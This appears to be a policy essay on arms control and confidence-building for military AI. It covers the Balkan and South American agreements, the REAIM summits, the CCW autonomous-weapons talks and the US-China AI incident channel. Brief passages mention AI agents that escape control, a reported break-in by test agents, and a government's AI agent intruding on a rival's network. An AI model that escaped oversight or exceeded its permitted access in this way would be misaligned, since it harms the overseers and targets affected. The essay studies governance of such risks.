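Serbia has been rearming. DW's *Serbia imports more arms than other Western Balkan states* (2026) reported that Albania, the region's next largest importer, bought about a sixth as much, and that Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, planned to double its military capabilities within eighteen months. Djokic told DW that the region's purchases were still modest by world standards. None of this has put Serbia near its ceilings, but some of the most worrying weapons fall outside them because the agreement limits how many combat aircraft a country has, not what they carry. Reuters' *NATO-partner Serbia admits buying Chinese missiles after photos leaked* (2026) reported that Vučić confirmed in March 2026 that Serbia had bought Chinese air-launched ballistic missiles, and that Croatia protested.

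The parties have not agreed on how to treat armed drones. If they decide that a drone is a combat aircraft, it counts towards the existing ceiling, which no party is close to reaching. If they make it a new category, they will have to renegotiate the agreement at the highest level while relations are poor. Either way, small, cheap drones would be hard to count. Police forces in Bosnia have also been buying armoured vehicles, most of which the agreement does not cover.

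Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008 and is not a party to the 1996 agreement. It has been turning its security force into an army since 2019. When Croatia, Albania and Kosovo signed a memorandum on defence cooperation in 2025, Vučić said that it violated the agreement, as Kosovo Online's *Vucic* reported. The charge was weak, because the agreement limits weapons and does not prohibit joint training. But it drew the agreement into the kind of political dispute that had rarely involved it before.

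A student-led movement defeated Vučić in an election in October 2026. Kington (2026), in *After Vucic ouster, Serbia’s weapons-buying habits are under the microscope*, expects Serbia to slow its weapons purchases. All four parties say they want to update the agreement, and a slowdown may make that easier.

### Were the three troubles absent?

Argentina and Brazil had no serious sequencing dispute with each other because their programmes were at a similar stage. Each had a secret enrichment plant to show, so they could exchange visits. Israel and Egypt had nothing comparable to exchange. The former Yugoslav states might well have argued for years over ratios, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did over troop numbers, but the Dayton agreement set default ratios that left them little to argue about. Such a default needs someone strong enough to impose it, as the United States and its allies were in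 1995.

Both agreements included every party that mattered from the start. Argentina and Brazil had no third nuclear rival nearby, whereas India has to consider China. The Florence talks included every army that had fought in Bosnia. Dayton also called for a wider regional balance "in and around the former Yugoslavia", and twenty states negotiated over it until 2001, when they settled for voluntary measures. The smaller Florence group agreed to binding limits, but it had also just been at war and had NATO troops on its territory.

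Both agreements, however, were also linked to other matters. The Florence limits were part of a peace treaty, and the South American inspections were part of a wider programme of economic and political cooperation. Linkage alone therefore does not cause collapse. In these two cases the other matter was already settled or moving forward, whereas progress on the CFE treaty had to wait for troops to leave Moldova.

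In both cases inspectors could also count what the agreement limited, such as kilograms of uranium or tanks. The agreements are under most strain over things that are harder to count, such as submarine fuel and small drones.

The rival explanation, that easier conflicts produce easier agreements, fits these two successes well. The dam settlement came before the first nuclear accord, and the Dayton peace came before the Florence limits. These governments might have stayed at peace with worse agreements or none, and two cases cannot rule that out. Lippert's comparison of European agreements also gives some support to this explanation, since the Florence Agreement limits national arsenals but was not exposed to the great-power rivalry that tended to undo such limits.

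Some evidence suggests that design mattered too. The Balkan inspections have continued through more than a decade of worsening relations, and through a war in Ukraine that set several of the outside observers against one another. ABACC has outlasted several pairs of Argentine and Brazilian presidents who were hostile to each other. Neither arrangement has faced a war between its own members, so they show only that a well-designed agreement can survive bad relations short of war. The Stockholm rules of 1986 were agreed without a prior settlement, but they didn't reduce anyone's forces.

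## Large forums on military AI: the REAIM summits and the UN autonomous weapons talks

The South American agreement had two members and the Balkan agreement had four. Most diplomacy on military AI since 2023 has taken place in much larger forums, which a government can attend whether or not its main rival does. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover all military uses of AI and produce voluntary texts. The UN talks in Geneva cover only autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and could in principle produce a treaty. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to endorse the latest REAIM text, and in November Russia refused to let the Geneva talks become negotiations.

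### What governments could do, and what they have done

Specialists have proposed many confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI. A 2021 CNAS paper suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet naval rules, and markings that would show a rival how autonomous a vehicle is. Puscas drew up a different list for UNIDIR. At a workshop in May 2024, officials from every region scored each measure from 1 to 4 on how politically acceptable it was and, separately, on how much good it would do.

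| Proposed measure | Acceptability | Impact | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 | Many have published defence AI strategies |
| Share good practice on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 | REAIM endorsers agree that robust testing matters |
| Hold talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 | REAIM's 2026 text left out a permanent forum for dialogue |
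| Explain how lawyers review AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 | REAIM endorsers support sharing information on national oversight, if security allows |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | The Geneva group adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 | The General Assembly called for a three-day informal exchange in 2026 |
| Give notice of deployments, mark autonomous systems, agree rules for incidents | Not scored | Not scored | No government appears to have adopted any of these |

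The scores come from one workshop, and differences of a few tenths mean little. But the measures that governments have carried out are mostly ones that each can manage alone, such as publishing a strategy. Puscas points out that these documents don't open a channel of communication between adversaries or settle how they would handle an incident involving AI. Even the yearly exchange of nuclear site lists between India and Pakistan requires both countries to take part.

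Governments also disagree about what CBMs are for. In the Geneva talks, Pakistan and the non-aligned countries have insisted that CBMs must not replace binding rules. Türkiye wanted to give them priority, and Britain argued that a treaty alone could not manage the risks. This disagreement resembles the sequencing dispute between Egypt and Israel in ACRS.

### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM and have led it since. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares the support for REAIM's three texts.

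| Summit | Main content | Endorsements | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call for responsible use | Over 50 | Both endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Over 60 | Only the United States endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training | 35 of the 85 attending, later 45 | Neither endorsed |

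The A Coruña text was more concrete than the earlier ones in some ways, but its drafters used only two of the five main recommendations that REAIM's commission made in September 2025. They left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals and other states were wary of paying for new institutions.

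The reasons the two largest military powers stayed out are unclear. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, gives no explanation from either government. China had not endorsed the Seoul text either, but the United States had endorsed both earlier texts under President Biden. The new text was not legally binding, so fear of a legal obligation cannot explain the American change. More likely, the Trump administration sees less need for international rules on military AI, as it also argued in Geneva that November. If so, the rival explanation gains support, because an election changed the American position while the format stayed much the same.

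Some American allies hesitated too. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and Europe, and uncertainty about where it would lead, made them reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even in a voluntary text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones to accept them.

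The list of 45 endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) partly fits that description. It includes 22 of the European Union's 27 members. Four of the other five, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, border Russia, but so do Finland and Ukraine, which endorsed the text.

The list also contains few pairs of rivals. It includes South Korea but not North Korea, Ukraine but not Russia, Pakistan but not India, and Armenia but not Azerbaijan. Greece and Türkiye are the main exception. Promises made mostly among friendly states may usefully improve how each army tests and uses its systems, but they cannot do much to stop two hostile armies from misreading each other.

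In February, RSIS saw no sign of whether there would be a fourth summit or who would host it. It thinks any further summit should work on putting the principles into practice instead of writing another text.

### The American declaration and the regional statements

The United States had also launched its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its signatories promised good practice and agreed to exchange experience. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, counts 58 signatories as of 2023 and describes them as mainly Western allies of the United States. The signatories held consultations afterwards, but the declaration's present status is unclear. Because it is voluntary, it could fall out of use without any state withdrawing or announcing it. This is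 more likely because the United States did not join the A Coruña text.

Regional groups have taken different approaches. West African states, Caribbean states, and a wider group of 33 Latin American and Caribbean states each called for binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2023 or 2024. NATO adopted voluntary principles for its members in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. The Philippines and Singapore are the only members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, on the A Coruña list.

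None of these amounts to a regional arms control dialogue. The southern statements are appeals for global rules, and NATO's principles concern one alliance's own forces. The lack of a regional dialogue may be a missed opportunity, because some officials at Puscas's workshop thought that confidence-building measures for cyberspace had worked well at the regional level. Others warned that separate regional talks would leave each group with its own standards.

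Support is broader at the UN General Assembly. In the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024, 165 states voted for a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. But a yes vote commits a government to very little. In a 2025 Assembly vote on AI and nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained, although the United States and China had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use those weapons.

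### The talks in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 that now has 128 members. Members add protocols on particular weapons to the treaty. There are five protocols so far, and each binds only the states that ratify it. Members make decisions by consensus, even on the agenda.

The states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and that more than 70 supported this a year later.

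The group adopted its elements in September 2026. The fullest summary of them and of what followed is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report based on the official documents. Under these elements, states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the time and area of operation, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

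The elements from the Geneva talks exclude attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing, which leaves out much of what worries people about military AI. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) describes an American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, killing 168 people by the Iranian count. A Military Times investigation traced the likely cause to an AI targeting system using old data that still classified the school as a military compound. Because people were still approving the targets, the Geneva rules would probably not apply. The REAIM principles on testing and human responsibility would apply, but they are not binding.

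The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected instead that the elements mostly restated general principles of existing law. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways their users cannot predict.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, to decide what the expert group should do next. They had three main proposals:

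- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year.
- Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days a year and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.
- The United States wanted a non-binding text, with ten days of meetings a year, a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031.

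Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to urge the CCW's members towards negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the governments that wanted binding rules.

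On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda, and the members never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rest of the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal to negotiate a protocol. On Friday, the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions".

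Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The claims about Russia's motives, such as that its delegates had no instructions to accept negotiations, come from informal conversations at the talks. The outcome is not in dispute. The expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 it must report on the instrument and recommend, again by consensus, whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

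The members agreed on Schialer's deadline and the American number of days, but left the instrument's legal force undecided. This goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group will now write an instrument, not just its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded and talked of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

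### What the two sides argued

The United States made a serious case for a non-binding text, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply at once without waiting for ratification. In its paper, the United States also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because the first version would have come out a year or two after the draft protocols that others proposed, though those would then have needed ratification. The argument about civilians may well be right for some weapons, but it is less convincing for unpredictable ones, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge the danger to civilians in advance.

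The states that wanted a treaty, which were in the majority, answered that the members had argued enough and should settle the remaining issues in a negotiation. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat who said that military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility".

Critics blame the consensus rule, and a majority vote on Friday night would indeed have started negotiations. But the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 under the same rule, before any army had used them. The major powers were willing to give up those lasers, but they expect autonomous weapons to matter a great deal in their next war. Those military interests explain why a few governments used the rule to stop the majority.

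Russia's reason for objecting so strongly to one word is less obvious. A protocol would have bound only the states that ratified it, so Russia could have let the talks begin and ignored the result. It may have objected because consenting to a protocol's adoption would have made its use of the banned weapons harder to defend. That would suggest that a rule can influence even states that have not ratified it.

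Russian and American delegates can help to draft because nothing they write commits them, just as nothing in ACRS was agreed until everything was. The members have put off the hardest question, legal force, until 2028. The talks have not collapsed, since the members can still adopt decisions. They will have collapsed if the group reports in 2028 that it cannot agree on legal force and the members only extend its mandate.

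### A treaty without the holdouts

Some campaigners want willing states to write a treaty outside the CCW. A group of governments did this for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2007 they gave up on getting the CCW to restrict these weapons and began the Oslo Process. Wan and colleagues list four differences from the CCW: the participants agreed on the goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. The participating states concluded the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, and Wan and colleagues put its membership at 111 states.

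The treaty's members gave up the weapon and destroyed large stockpiles, and a government that uses the weapon now has to justify doing so. The treaty is still active, and its members met in Laos in the autumn of 2026.

The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined the treaty, however. Russia and Ukraine have both openly used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Wan and colleagues say that the treaty has damaged the reputations of those who use cluster munitions. That is plausible, but the damage was not enough to stop either army once it needed the shells. In 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave, because it wanted to be able to use cluster munitions against a Russian attack.

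An earlier CCW negotiation shows another drawback. In 2011, members considered a protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the Oslo treaty. The United States supported it, and the other countries with large stockpiles might have accepted it. Members of the Oslo treaty blocked it because they thought it would undermine their stricter rules. They may have been right, but as a result the countries with most of the remaining stockpiles accepted no limits.

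A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do less than the one on cluster munitions. Cluster munitions leave unexploded bombs on the ground that investigators can photograph. Whether a drone chose its own target may depend on a software setting that nobody outside the army can see, so it would be harder to shame the user. The states most likely to stay out, including the United States, Russia and Israel, are among the leading developers.

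Governments with dangerous neighbours have a further reason to hesitate. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones, and that every state with advanced technology should take part. 日本時事新聞 supports that position, arguing that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons. This is the missing-party problem, and it applies to any state willing to join a treaty when its main rival is not.

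How much that matters depends on what the treaty requires. A ban on a class of weapon would put Japan at a serious disadvantage if China kept the weapon. A duty to keep a responsible commander in charge, or to be able to stop a weapon that malfunctions, would be a much smaller burden, because a competent army wants both anyway. Willing states could adopt such duties without waiting for their rivals, much as India and Pakistan agreed on how to behave without agreeing on how many weapons to hold. The campaigners also want bans, and for those they will have to choose between a strict treaty that the main developers ignore and a weaker one that a few of them might join.

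## The United States and China on AI

The United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña text, but since 2024 they have dealt directly with each other on AI. Their leaders have made one short commitment on nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up an *incident channel*, a line for one government to tell the other about a dangerous event and ask for an explanation. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these agreements has yet been tested in a crisis, and China has twice cut off talks with the United States in disputes over Taiwan.

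### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

The leaders got further in Peru on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. The commitment required little of them, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Lora Saalman of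 SIPRI, who thought it an important point of agreement even though both countries seemed to be building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). He and Xi agreed there to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first of these talks in New York on 20 September. Four days later Xi met Trump at the White House, and each government then published a list of what they had agreed. The two leaders met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies.

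### Two accounts of the same agreements

The two governments' September lists, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical on the dialogue and the incident channel. The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two sides agreed on establishing an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
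| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Military decisions, November | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved | Xi said AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning the military |

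The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence." According to the White House, the Chinese agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's published texts do not use it. The disagreement matters little in itself, but it shows that each government felt free to describe a shared decision in its own terms. It could matter more if officials ever had to decide which events the channel covers, because specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human.

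The Chinese government is vaguer when it reports what Xi said than when it lists outcomes. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes its account of the September meeting, in which Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The list of outcomes summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) was as concrete as the American one. For Shenzhen, there seems to be only the vaguer kind of text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks, and also reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

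The stronger claim about Shenzhen therefore rests on Bessent's description of the agreement in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. Bessent first said that humans were to be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI was not to be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that nobody was to launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

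These are different promises. Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and an AI system then chooses and attacks hundreds of targets without anyone reviewing them. The general's order satisfies the third version, but the attacks break the first and perhaps the second. Very few people think a computer should start a war by itself, and most of the current argument about military AI is about cases like this air campaign.

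The agreement Bessent described is probably real. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, so Xi could have accepted a similar principle without changing Chinese policy. But only one party has described the agreement, in an interview, which leaves little to hold either government to. The 2024 nuclear commitment was also short, but both governments endorsed the same sentence.

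### Whether the channel works

On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions the dialogue or the direct line. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place, whether officials counted the summit as that exchange, or whether anyone could use the line today.

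The line's purpose is not settled either. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not name the people who would staff the line or describe what would follow an alert.

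In *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's report on the September talks, Bessent speaks of agreeing on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and hackers who work for no government. It makes sense to start with these dangers because neither government wants them, and the break-in by OpenAI's test agents that July had made the first one concrete.

Accidents involving the armed forces seem to fall under a separate arrangement. According to the same Xinhua list of outcomes, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI system run by one country's military that damages the other's networks could fall under either arrangement or neither, and officials would have to work out which channel to use while the damage was going on.

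### What the experts proposed

American and Chinese specialists had suggested more detailed rules two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. They belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

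Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who wrote the recommendations, were worried about how quickly AI could escalate a conflict. If one country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity on its networks and responds automatically, the other country's system could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Both governments may then have minutes to decide whether they are at war, without yet knowing whether a person ordered any of it. The danger is greatest if the network under attack controls nuclear weapons, because a government that thinks it is about to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike first.

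Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" too, because without one the two countries could use the phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy. Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen agreement, which suggests how easily that could happen.

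Jiang's other proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. Either government could use it to say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. But the two militaries already have a crisis hotline, and Chinese officials did not answer when the United States called in February 2023 about a Chinese balloon that had drifted over American territory. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that this was not an isolated lapse, because Chinese officers cannot speak to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

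If Freeman is right, a line that depends on conversation will be too slow for the case Jiang describes. It might still be useful for messages that need no reply. An official could send a prepared notice about a runaway AI system, much like the forms India and Pakistan use for missile tests. Each leadership would have to authorise such notices in advance, which goes well beyond agreeing that a channel should exist.

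### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control and make more sense as confidence-building measures. They do not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

Whether a hotline counts as arms control is partly a matter of definition, since Schelling and Halperin's broad sense of the term would include it. But Lonergan's narrower use has a practical advantage, because it keeps people from judging a channel between the United States and China by whether it slows the AI race. A channel that prevented one misunderstanding would have succeeded, even if both countries kept developing AI as fast as they could.

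The United States and China may have been able to set up the channel because both want to lead in technology, and governments with that aim can accept a telephone line much more easily than a limit on what they may build. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

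Lonergan wrote two weeks before Shenzhen. An agreement to keep humans in military decisions, if there is one, goes beyond a confidence-building measure because it restricts what each army may do, not only what it tells the other. It would be closer to the Indian and Pakistani pledge not to attack nuclear sites. That pledge is written down, however, and a government would know if its reactor had been bombed, whereas no outsider can see whether a person or a program approved a strike.

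### The naval agreement of 1972

The best Cold War precedent for the US-China arrangements is the Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s their warships shadowed each other, and crews on both sides deliberately took risks. In May 1967 an American destroyer and Soviet warships scraped against each other in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing the bomber's crew.

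Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval officers did most of the negotiating. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused, so the two sides settled for rules of conduct. They signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required captains to keep well clear of one another and use agreed signals. It barred them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. Each navy promised three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. The two sides exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review them.

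The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board in September 1983. The two sides postponed the 1985 meeting after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but they did not end the practice. The Soviet Union had walked out of two sets of nuclear talks in the meantime.

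Several things probably helped. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had, so it did not matter who was ahead. Naval officers ran it and met in private. Both navies had sailors at risk. Nobody needed inspectors, because the crew of the other ship saw what had happened and often filmed it.

An AI incident channel would lack one advantage of a naval one, which is that both sides know when an incident has happened. A captain gains nothing by keeping quiet about a collision, because the other captain already knows about it. A government whose AI agent has broken into a rival's network may be the only party that knows. If it called, it would reveal an intrusion that the rival might never have noticed, and the rival might not believe it was an accident. The channel depends on the government at fault reporting itself, so that government will need some assurance that it will be treated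 better for giving early warning than for staying silent.

The naval rules covered signals and safe distances, so they could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The Americans said they had a right of passage, and the Soviets said the warships were trespassing.

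### How the American and Chinese navies fared

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 1998, set up regular meetings on safety but contained no rules for encounters between their ships or aircraft. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The two militaries did not agree on rules of behaviour for ships until 2014 and for aircraft until 2015.

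China objects that these encounters happen near its own coast, because American ships and aircraft go there to watch it. It argues that the Americans should prevent collisions by staying away, and that rules making the patrols safer would only encourage more of them. The Americans answer that international law lets them operate there, and that they would not object to Chinese ships doing the same off the United States. The Soviet Union had less reason to make this complaint, because its fleet spent much of its time following American carriers around the world.

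The talks have also depended on politics. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not attend a scheduled online meeting, and the two sides blamed each other over the agenda. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 and resumed them in April 2024. They continued after Trump returned to office, with meetings in Shanghai and Hawaii in 2025.

The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions of American aircraft by Chinese ones from the autumn of 2021 to the autumn of 2023, more than in the previous ten years. American officials said the number dropped sharply after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The drop began several months before the maritime safety talks resumed, so a decision by the Chinese leadership probably caused it, and the talks probably had little to do with it.

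### Taiwan

China's government regards Taiwan as part of China, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. China responded with large military exercises around Taiwan, including missile launches over it. China also cancelled the maritime talks and two other sets of defence talks with the United States, and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and several other subjects. The two militaries therefore lost their regular meetings on avoiding accidents when the risk of an accident had risen.

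The leaders restored the military contacts in November 2023. That month American and Chinese officials also held their first talks on nuclear arms control in several years. China suspended the talks in July 2024. Its foreign ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere that such talks needed.

China has a reasonable argument for stopping the talks, since it is odd to discuss restraint with a government that is arming Taiwan, the other side in the war China is most likely to fight. The United States replies that the talks exist to make that war less dangerous, so a crisis over Taiwan is the worst time to stop them. China also lost little by showing its anger this way. Its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American one and has been growing quickly, so it was not seeking limits.

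Four months after that suspension, Xi and Biden issued their statement on human control over nuclear weapons. China was evidently willing to make a nuclear commitment at the highest level while refusing the meetings where officials might have worked out what it meant. The statement did not commit either military to a process. The same could happen with AI. If relations soured, both governments might keep repeating that humans must stay in control but stop responding to each other through the channel.

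The dispute over Taiwan is still unresolved. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, wrote in September that an arms package worth more than $14 billion was waiting for a White House review, and that it expected China to press for further delay. In Shenzhen, Xi warned the American side to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan, and Xinhua reports Trump as saying that the United States does not support the island's independence. The AI dialogue has therefore begun while Washington is holding back the kind of sale that ended the nuclear talks. Nobody knows how Beijing would treat the dialogue if the sale went through.

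### Chips, tariffs and copied models

The first AI session in September was part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said it took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs, were in charge. In China's foreign ministry, the arms control department handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States divides the subject among several agencies.

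Keeping the dialogue with the trade negotiators has advantages. They had already held eight rounds, both presidents listen to them, and China has so far aimed its Taiwan protests mainly at military and nuclear talks. The disadvantage is that AI safety is then discussed alongside subjects on which each side wants concessions. China could ask for chips in return for its cooperation, or the United States could offer them, and the dialogue itself would become something to bargain with.

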